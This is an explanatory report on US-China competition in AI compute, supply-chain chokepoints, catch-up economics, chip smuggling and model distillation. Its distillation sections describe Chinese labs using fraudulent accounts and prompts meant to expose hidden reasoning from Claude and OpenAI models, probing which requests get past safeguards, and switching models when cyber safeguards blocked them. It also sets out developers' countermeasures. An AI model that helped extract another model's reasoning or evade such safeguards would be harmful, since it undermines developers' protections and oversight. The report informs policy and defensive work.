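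China's share also depends on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to put it at 11 per cent when measured in gigawatts of power. Chinese-owned chips evidently do less computing per watt.

These shares don't measure how much compute one developer can use in a single training run. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Chip ownership is also a poor guide to who trains the models, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch assigns those chips to the cloud companies that rent them out.

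Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. This matches the count by location, while the customs count gives 82 per cent. They call these two countries "producer states" and all others "dependent states". The difference between the counts matters little for the other countries, because the remaining 10 to 18 per cent seems unlikely to include a third producer.

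### Investment and notable models

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to 1. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, warns that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, complicate this comparison. The figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own revenue. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five big American cloud and internet companies would spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. This ratio of about 7.5 to 1 is very close to the ratio in compute, so capital spending is probably a better guide than private investment to who can buy chips.

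American developers can also more easily pay for the next round of investment. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

Models are spread much more evenly across countries. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. China leads in a longer list of 164 "frontier" models from the same year, which Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes from Epoch data. Chinese organisations released 79 of these models and American ones 68. A list that long must include many models well behind the best, and each counts as much as the leader, so the totals are weak evidence of which country is ahead.

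### An index of concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each participant's percentage share and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index sums the squares of participants' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five countries with equal shares would score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal participants that would produce it. American merger authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

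With Epoch's customs figures, the index for national shares of compute is

72² + 10² = 5,184 + 100 = 5,284

The remaining 18 per cent adds almost nothing to the index if many countries share it, and 324 points if one country has it all. The index therefore lies between about 5,280 and 5,610, which is more concentrated than if two countries each held half. Counting clusters by location gives about 5,850, and counting by owner gives at least 5,090. New compute is becoming more concentrated. The American share of it alone contributed 78² = 6,084 points in the first half of 2026, up from less than 4,000 in each year to 2024.

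The index shows whether shares are concentrated in one or two countries or spread across many, but it doesn't show whether the second country is catching up with the first, which matters for export controls. If China's share doubled from 10 to 20 per cent at the expense of smaller countries, the index would rise by about 300 points, indicating more concentration, even though the United States would have a much stronger rival.

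The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of participants' percentage shares, also depends on whether the participants are companies or countries. The five American companies that own 71 per cent of the world's compute would contribute about 1,000 points if they had equal shares. Treated as one country, they contribute 71² = 5,041. The company figure is relevant to a competition authority, and the country figure to a foreign government wondering whether Washington could cut off its supply.

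### Up the supply chain

Akimitsu applied the index to each step from the finished model back to the minerals, and concluded that concentration rises steeply toward the raw materials. The table gives the main results. The country figures for model usage, cloud and memory are calculated from the shares behind Akimitsu's results.

| Step | Largest share | Index by company | Index by country | Home of the main suppliers |
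|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19%, one company | 1,150 | about 5,400 | China, United States |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three companies | 1,410 | at least 3,970 | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57%, SK Hynix | 4,174 | about 6,700 | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | at least 8,100 | Taiwan |
| EUV lithography | 100%, ASML | 10,000 | 10,000 | Netherlands |
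| Rare-earth processing | 90%, China | – | 8,100 | China |
| Graphite processing | 93%, China | – | 8,649 | China |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | – | 9,804 | China |

Akimitsu measures the upper rows by company and the minerals by country, which makes the rise in concentration towards the raw materials look steeper than it is. In high-bandwidth memory, for example, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent, which give Akimitsu's index of 4,174. But SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, and combining them raises the index to about 6,700. Between model usage and lithography, concentration increases almost ninefold when measured by company but roughly doubles when measured by country. The steps nearest the raw materials are still the most concentrated.

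The model figures need the most caution. They come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese models had about 66 per cent of its activity in July 2026 and American ones 33 per cent. One platform, popular with developers who compare prices, can't represent the whole market. Akimitsu also reports that the index for the nationality of frontier developers rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. The 2025 shares, 48 per cent for China and 41 per cent for the United States, give an index of about 4,000.

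Several steps in the supply chain have no full concentration index. Nvidia supplies 86 per cent of AI accelerators (the processors that do the calculations) by Akimitsu's figure, while Stanford HAI puts its share of total compute at just over 60 per cent. The right figure probably depends on whether the market includes the chips that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres. Squaring Nvidia's share gives a partial index of about 7,400 or 3,600, and either way the United States has jurisdiction over the leading designer. Three companies supply 74 per cent of chip-design software, and the two largest, Synopsys and Cadence, are American.

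Taiwan makes 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, according to a 2021 estimate. The share may be somewhat lower now because TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona. Japan's role is in materials and tools. Five companies make 90 per cent of silicon wafers, and the two largest, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are Japanese. Another five supply 70 per cent of chipmaking equipment: three American companies, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

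A company's home country does not determine which government can stop its production. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, list the steps in the AI supply chain linked to a country's companies separately from those that take place on its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine steps, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one step, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link alone gives a government control. Micron, for example, is American but makes much of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan, so three governments have some power over it.

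The most concentrated manufacturing steps have also been the ones short of capacity. Shortages of packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025, according to one of Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the Washington research institute CNAS (2026) found that new factories take years to build. While the shortage lasts, a supplier that turns away Chinese customers can sell the same chips or memory to someone else. In a glut, turning them away would cost the supplier far more.

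### Why a high share is not always leverage

A supplier can use its position in two ways: it can raise the price or withhold the product. For minerals, Akimitsu argues, only withholding is a serious threat. A price rise increases the cost of the final product in proportion to the input's share of that cost:

percentage rise in product cost ≈ cost share × percentage rise in input price

If a $30,000 processor depended on $3 worth of gallium, a tenfold rise in the gallium price would add $27, less than 0.1% of the processor's price. But if the factory could not buy gallium at all, it might have to stop production.

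How badly a supply disruption would affect computing depends on substitutes, which the concentration index doesn't measure. Processors are made of silicon, while gallium goes mostly into compounds for power electronics, radio equipment and the optical parts of data-centre networks. Cobalt refining scores 6,241 on the index, with China at 79 per cent, but cobalt is used mainly in batteries, and more than half of electric-car batteries now contain none.

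Mineral refining could also become less concentrated over time, because other countries could build refineries again. Akimitsu compared each mineral's known reserves with its refining and found that reserves were always more widely spread. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 per cent of the world's graphite, and it has only 1.3 per cent of cobalt reserves. The refineries are in China because companies built them there, often with lower costs than their foreign rivals.

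Gallium supplies may be the quickest to replace, despite gallium's score of 9,804. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the intermediate material in making aluminium. Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add recovery equipment without opening a mine. Akimitsu cites one estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production.

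Rare earths score lower but would be harder to do without. The best-known substitute for a rare-earth magnet has about a tenth of its strength, less than 5 per cent of old magnets get recycled, and a new mine can take a decade or more. The Chinese incumbent can also cut its prices until a new refinery fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Akimitsu therefore recommends that governments guarantee purchases or a minimum price.

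The same test favours the Netherlands in lithography. ASML's position does not depend on geology either, but EUV machines took decades to develop and have no close substitute. A later section covers China's attempt to build its own.

### From central position to coercion

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how positions like these become political power. Global networks for payments, data or production tend to grow around a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by connecting where everyone else already connects. Companies build the hubs for commercial reasons, but each hub falls under some government's jurisdiction, and that government can use it against others if its own laws and agencies allow.

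Farrell and Newman describe two forms of this power. The chokepoint effect is the ability to cut an adversary off. In 2012, for example, American pressure led the European Union to make the Belgian payment-messaging service SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. The panopticon effect is the ability to learn about others from the traffic that passes through the hub.

American chip controls both create a chokepoint and gather information. The licence requirement is the chokepoint, and the foreign direct product rule extends it to hubs in Taiwan and elsewhere that the United States does not govern. The November 2026 rule also gathers information. According to ChinaTalk, it lets exporters avoid some licence requirements on shipments to American-headquartered buyers if they report those shipments monthly, and it requires data centres to answer questions about who their customers are.

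China has used the same kind of power against the United States. In 2023, it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, it banned exports of both to the United States. Akimitsu notes that the price of gallium outside China then rose sharply. China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

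China went further with its rare-earth controls. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, which are used in hard drives and the motors of chipmaking machines. In October it announced that some goods made in other countries would need a Chinese licence if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and that it would review applications for uses in advanced chipmaking case by case. The October measures closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended them under the same truce.

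China and the United States can therefore each interrupt the other's production. China can cut off gallium without help from other countries. The United States can do the same with chip design, but it needs the Netherlands to restrict EUV machines, Taiwan to restrict packaging and South Korea to restrict most high-bandwidth memory. It doesn't always need all three, because a chip can't be finished if any one of these inputs is missing, and the Dutch government can keep EUV machines out of China on its own.

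China seems to have more to lose than the United States from a broad disruption. Epoch modelled a shock to Taiwan and a separation of the US and Chinese economies, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate covers only chips, where China is weakest, and a similar calculation for minerals would give a different result.

Using a chokepoint also encourages others to develop alternatives. Since China imposed export controls on gallium in 2023, companies have announced gallium-recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. American chip controls have given Chinese companies the same incentive to replace foreign suppliers. Adding gallium recovery to an existing refinery is far easier than developing a substitute for an EUV machine, so China's hold on gallium will probably weaken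 sooner than the Dutch hold on lithography.

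## How followers catch up with less computing power

China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, yet since 2023 its best models have trailed by an average of only seven months. This is partly because reaching a given level of performance takes less compute each year, so a follower can match the leader's earlier results with fewer chips. Followers can also train on the outputs of the leader's models, or skip training and download a model that someone else has published.

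### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the falling cost of training to two sources. Hardware improves, so a dollar buys more operations, and algorithms improve, so each operation adds more to the model's performance. They write performance p as a function of investment i:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here fₕ converts dollars into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time.

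Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021, a roughly 200-fold fall. The price performance of AI chips doubled roughly every two years, which explains about a fourfold fall. The remaining factor of about 50 probably came mostly from better algorithms. That fits another estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite, that the compute needed for this task halved every nine months.

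Better algorithms save compute in several ways. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through only part of the network. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, so it does less than a tenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model the same size. Developers have also learned to better balance model size with the amount of training data, and to remove text that does little to improve the model.

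Cheaper training has two effects, according to Pilz and colleagues. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount gets a better model. They illustrate this with three developers with large, medium and small budgets, and a capability none can reach at first. As efficiency improves, the developer with the largest budget reaches it first, then the medium one, and eventually the smallest. By then the largest has moved on to capabilities the others still cannot afford.

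Chinese developers could therefore reproduce one American result after another without shortening the American lead. The lead does shrink if performance on a task reaches a ceiling, as it did in the early 2000s for reading handwritten digits. For such a task, denying chips only delays the point when both sides are equally good. Where models compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead can bring most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare defences, for example by finding software flaws before attackers can.

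### A formula for the lag

Suppose a leader trains its models with R times as much compute as a follower. Both increase their training compute c-fold a year, and better algorithms make each operation g times as effective each year. Effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, then grows by a factor of c × g a year for both. If the follower has effective compute E today, the leader has R × E. After T years the follower has E × (c × g)ᵀ, so it reaches the leader's present level when

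(c × g)ᵀ = R

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the lag in years:

T = ln R / ln(c × g)

Let c = 5, slightly more than the fourfold yearly growth that Pilz and colleagues cite for the largest training runs since 2010, and let g = 3. For a leader with ten times the follower's compute,

T = ln 10 / ln 15 = 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months

The lag is about 6 months if R is 4 and about 15 months if R is 30. Because the formula uses the logarithm of R, each doubling of the leader's advantage adds about three months. An export control that halves the follower's compute therefore adds about three months to the lag, whether the follower started with a quarter of the leader's compute or a thirtieth.

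Analysts disagree about g, and their estimates for language models include about 3, about 6, and a range from 16 to 60. The estimates probably differ partly because some measure how much more efficient the leading developers' methods become each year, while others measure how little compute a later developer needed to match an older model. The later developer may also have had better data or the outputs of a stronger model, which would make g look larger. The table keeps c at 5 and shows the lag in months for each estimate of g.

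| Yearly gain from algorithms (g) | Lag if R = 4 | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 30 | Added by halving the follower's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 15.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 1.5 |

A given cut in compute can cause half as long a delay at the highest estimate of g as at the lowest. Even at g = 60, a follower with a thirtieth of the leader's compute trails by seven months.

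The national totals fit the lower estimates fairly well. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, about 7, the formula gives just under nine months with g = 3 and seven months with g = 6. But a country's total compute is only a rough guide to the size of its largest training run.

Individual models suggest that followers catch up faster. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, released five months earlier. That makes R about 11, so with g = 3 the formula predicts a lag of nearly 11 months, but Kimi K2.5 was between 5.7 and 7.6 months behind. g would have to be about 9 to produce a lag of 7.6 months, and about 33 to produce a lag of 5.7 months.

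This check is weak. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and Moonshot may have trained on American models' outputs, which would make its algorithms look better than they were. Compute is also only one influence on a model's score. Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 86 times as many as for Kimi K2.5, but Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

### Where the formula breaks down

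The formula assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate, but Chinese companies' stock of chips has grown only about 2.2-fold a year. If a follower's training compute grew at that rate and g were 3, a tenfold disadvantage would take nearly 15 months to make up instead of 10. The leader, whose compute grows fivefold a year, would still have been at the follower's current level only 10 months earlier. This is one reason the lag that analysts measure by looking back can understate how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level.

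The formula also assumes that both sides learn of better algorithms at the same time. OpenAI published the architecture and data behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that such methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies.

If the leader keeps each improvement secret for six months, its advantage in effective compute grows from R to R × √g. With R at 10, this adds about two and a half months to the follower's lag if g is 3 and nearly four months if g is 16. So if algorithms improve very fast, chip controls delay followers less and secrecy about methods delays them more.

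Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, helps the follower. If it saves 60 per cent of the follower's compute, a tenfold disadvantage acts like a fourfold one, and the lag falls from ten months to six. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the actual saving.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the student learns from a stronger model called the teacher. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains on a model's outputs without permission.

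The student's developer chooses the skills it wants the student to learn, such as repairing software, and collects many prompts that call for them. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. Answers are most useful when they include the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before it replies, because the student can then learn the method as well as the result. The developer then throws out wrong or badly written answers, often using another model to check them.

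Training on the remaining answers is called supervised fine-tuning. The student reads a prompt and predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training software adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's next token more likely. Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts difficult problems and the software strengthens whatever led to a correct solution. The teacher can also grade these attempts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude for such grading.

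CNAS (2026) explains why learning from examples and reinforcement learning strengthen each other. A student model that has learned from good examples can solve more reinforcement learning problems, so it can learn from harder ones. Distillation lets a follower start this cycle at a high level of ability instead of working up to it.

Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, but it can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems. These findings come from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, carried by Khaleej Times in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of compute because they can pay for one difficult answer and use it repeatedly.

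### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

OpenAI made the first of the year's accusations in February 2026, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that OpenAI attributed DeepSeek's rapid progress to efforts to "free-ride" on American models. In passages of the memo quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect outputs automatically and had hidden their access behind outside routing services.

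Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax later that month, saying the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its second report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared in September and covered seven laboratories. The table gives Anthropic's own counts of exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | February report | September report |
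|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

The September total is about 12 times February's, but this doesn't show how fast the practice grew, because the reports cover different laboratories and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. SenseTime allegedly bought recorded conversations from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly ran a reselling service through a shell company to collect its customers' exchanges with American models.

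Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is true, anyone who tried those models through the companies' services may sometimes have been judging Claude's answers. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running the downloaded weights themselves.

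The most prominent accusation concerned Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report supports only part of Kratsios's claim. It describes a large Moonshot campaign, but mainly against the older Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai.

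On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the campaign began on 1 July and that OpenAI had shut it down by 28 July. More than 15,000 users had sent similar prompts meant to expose the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked only a core group of them to Moonshot and said that nobody had broken into its systems. The busiest days were 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Kimi K3's announcement, so most of this material probably came too late for that model, though it could have helped a successor.

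None of the three laboratories that Anthropic named in February had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said that American accusations lacked a factual and legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had told their American counterparts that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters.

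### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies had seen the same actors on their systems. Outsiders can't check these attributions without the account records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls. Still, OpenAI reports similar behaviour by two of the same laboratories, and Reuters found in Chinese documents that training on American models' outputs is common in Chinese industry. The practice is therefore well established, but the evidence for how much of it relied on fraud, and how much it improved any particular model, comes mostly from the American companies.

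Test results offer some indirect evidence of distillation. Kimi K3 did much worse on cyber tests than expected from its general scores, and *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, from The Decoder, points out that distillation could explain this. Claude blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. But weaker models also fall behind on long, difficult tasks in other fields, so the gap could have arisen without distillation.

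Anthropic says that before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, its researchers gave up on Fable's cyber abilities because of the safeguards and turned to another American company's best model. Ruberry reports that GLM-5.3 then did so well at hacking that Anthropic publicly warned about it, comparing it with Claude Mythos. This sequence fits Anthropic's account, but it doesn't show how GLM-5.3 would have scored without the extra data.

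Both sides of the export-control debate can use these findings. If Chinese progress depends on American outputs, that progress is weaker evidence that Chinese developers can make up for a shortage of chips through innovation. Anthropic also argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and that chip controls therefore limit it.

That last claim needs a qualification, because the copied answers themselves are cheap to train on. Suppose that each of Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, or about 300 billion in all. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so for a model like Qwen3-235B the total is

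6 × 22 billion × 300 billion ≈ 4 × 10²² operations

This is less than 1 per cent of the 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for the model's whole training. Most of the computing power goes into building a student model good enough to benefit from the copying, and into reinforcement learning afterwards. Chip controls can limit both of these steps, but they would hardly affect the copying itself.

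### Countermeasures

Anthropic began by looking for repetitive prompts and for accounts that acted together. It now tries to trace a whole network of accounts to one organisation before acting, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When it banned one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic soon moved to another group. Anthropic also shares what it finds with other developers and cloud companies.

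The company has also made its outputs less useful for training other models. Claude summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and since Fable 5.1, new customers who connect to Claude through their own software can't alter earlier parts of a conversation in ways that help expose the reasoning. Users who show signs of reselling access or working from an unsupported country may have to prove their identity.

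These defences make distillation harder but don't stop it. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 trial requests to see which would reveal Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that a distiller can start learning from a frontier model almost as soon as it is released. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Withholding a model may be the surest protection, but the developer then gives up most of the revenue.

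The US government has so far relied mainly on warnings. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA advised developers to detect distillation, change their models' responses when they suspect it and share intelligence. By mid-October the government had listed no company for distillation, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A listing might do little to further restrict these companies' access to compute, since they already need licences for the best American chips. It could have more effect by scaring off foreign customers and partners.

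Two bills would go further. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, arguing that it would buy the United States time to develop its models safely. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance for companies. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, so any law has to distinguish a covert campaign from ordinary research. A network of fake accounts is clearly a covert campaign, but a company that buys transcripts from a data vendor is much harder to classify.

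### What open weights change

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot delete the copies others have downloaded or stop skilled users from removing its safeguards. The Decoder quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

For most countries, open weights matter more than cheaper training. By the lag formula with g = 3, a country with a thousandth of the leader's training compute would need about two and a half years to train a model equal to today's leading model. If it instead downloads the best open-weight model, it is only as far behind the frontier as that model is.

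Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. These figures are somewhat inconsistent, because the frontier has lately risen by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes seven months. Kimi K2.6 was slightly further behind than the four-month average, at about five months.

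The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. One executive told NDTV that there would soon be no gap. But Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and the newest comparisons, from November, show them falling further behind again.

American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a November report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees. Airbnb told them it uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built the main model for its Cursor coding tool on one from Moonshot. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and sensitive infrastructure. They also concluded that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. A ban on government use would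 limit American dependence on these models but would not affect copies in other countries.

### Serving a model still takes chips

Downloading an open-weight model is free, but the hardware to run it is expensive. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max Preview, which the company says it will release with open weights, has 2.4 trillion parameters. Stored at 8 bits each, they take up 2,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an operator needs 30 of them just to hold one copy. If that copy could answer 300 people at once, serving a million simultaneous users would take 100,000 chips. Operators can reduce the number by storing each parameter in fewer bits, usually with some loss of quality.

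A small research group or a criminal can therefore use a powerful open-weight model on a few servers, and chip controls will hardly affect them. A government that wants to give the model to its whole civil service, or a company that wants to sell it worldwide, needs a data centre. Even after chip controls have failed to stop a country from obtaining the weights, they can still limit how widely it uses the model.

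Moonshot reached this limit itself. NDTV reports that less than two days after launching Kimi K3, the company said demand had brought its computing infrastructure close to capacity. It stopped taking new subscriptions while it added more chips, and split its service into separate plans for general use and coding to manage the load. Moonshot had enough compute to train a model that ranked near the top of the leaderboards, but not enough to serve everyone who wanted it, so it turned away customers whose fees would have helped pay for its next training run.

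## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

A Chinese developer that cannot legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip can still use one smuggled into China through a third country, or rent time on one in a foreign data centre. Smuggling has broken American export rules since 2022. Renting seemed lawful until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted it in November 2026.

### How the two routes work

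Smuggling usually starts with a purchase that looks ordinary. A trading company in a country where the chips need no licence orders servers and names a local data centre as their destination. After delivery, it repacks the servers, gives customs a false description and ships them to China or Hong Kong. The manufacturer may deal only with the first buyer.

When a developer rents computing power, the chips stay where they are. The developer sends its code and training data to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, trains the model there and downloads it. The trained model fits on an ordinary hard disk.

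Smuggling chips into China and renting computing power to Chinese customers both raise chip imports in the same countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips while BIS was tightening its controls on China. Local companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers, and smugglers probably moved some of the chips on to China. Import figures alone don't show how many chips were smuggled and how many went into those data centres.

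### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers infer the number from sales to suspicious intermediaries, chips offered by Chinese dealers, and court cases. Their estimates therefore have wide ranges. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of about 290,000 to 1.6 million.

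The two estimates are compatible because Epoch covers a longer period and counts each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as more than one H100. If Epoch's median estimate were added to the AI compute that Chinese companies are known to own, smuggled chips would make up just over a third of the total. The share would be a fifth at the low end of Epoch's range and nearly three-fifths at the high end.

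Court cases show how the smuggling works. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with sending 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a Florida company that claimed to deal in real estate. A month later, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Warehouse workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

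In the largest case, brought in March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. The prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, many for customers in China, and that the defendants showed dummy servers to auditors.

If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, the Texas and New York cases would involve about 66,000 chips. Even if all of them reached China, that is a tenth of Epoch's median estimate. Either most smuggling has escaped prosecution or the median is too high.

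### Megaspeed and Nvidia's leadership

In October 2025, The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips, was helping Chinese companies get around the controls. Nvidia said its own checks had found no diversion. According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch has since reported that the US government wanted to put Megaspeed on an entity list. These reports don't establish that Megaspeed broke the law.

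The case drew more attention in November 2026, when it became part of a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* notes that Beijing denies the allegation. ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had asked him to attend a closed-door briefing a week before he resigned.

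Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as CEO on 23 November, after President Trump urged it to (Peck, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The board said it saw no national security risk in his return, though its inquiry continues. It has set up a committee of independent directors to monitor export compliance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access three days after the resignation. The scandal may have affected the timing, but officials can't have written a 132-page rule in three days. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

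### Whether renting was ever lawful

The 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad applies to advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Most companies understood this to cover chips that a Chinese company bought or received. Under this reading, a Malaysian company could buy the chips for itself and rent them out.

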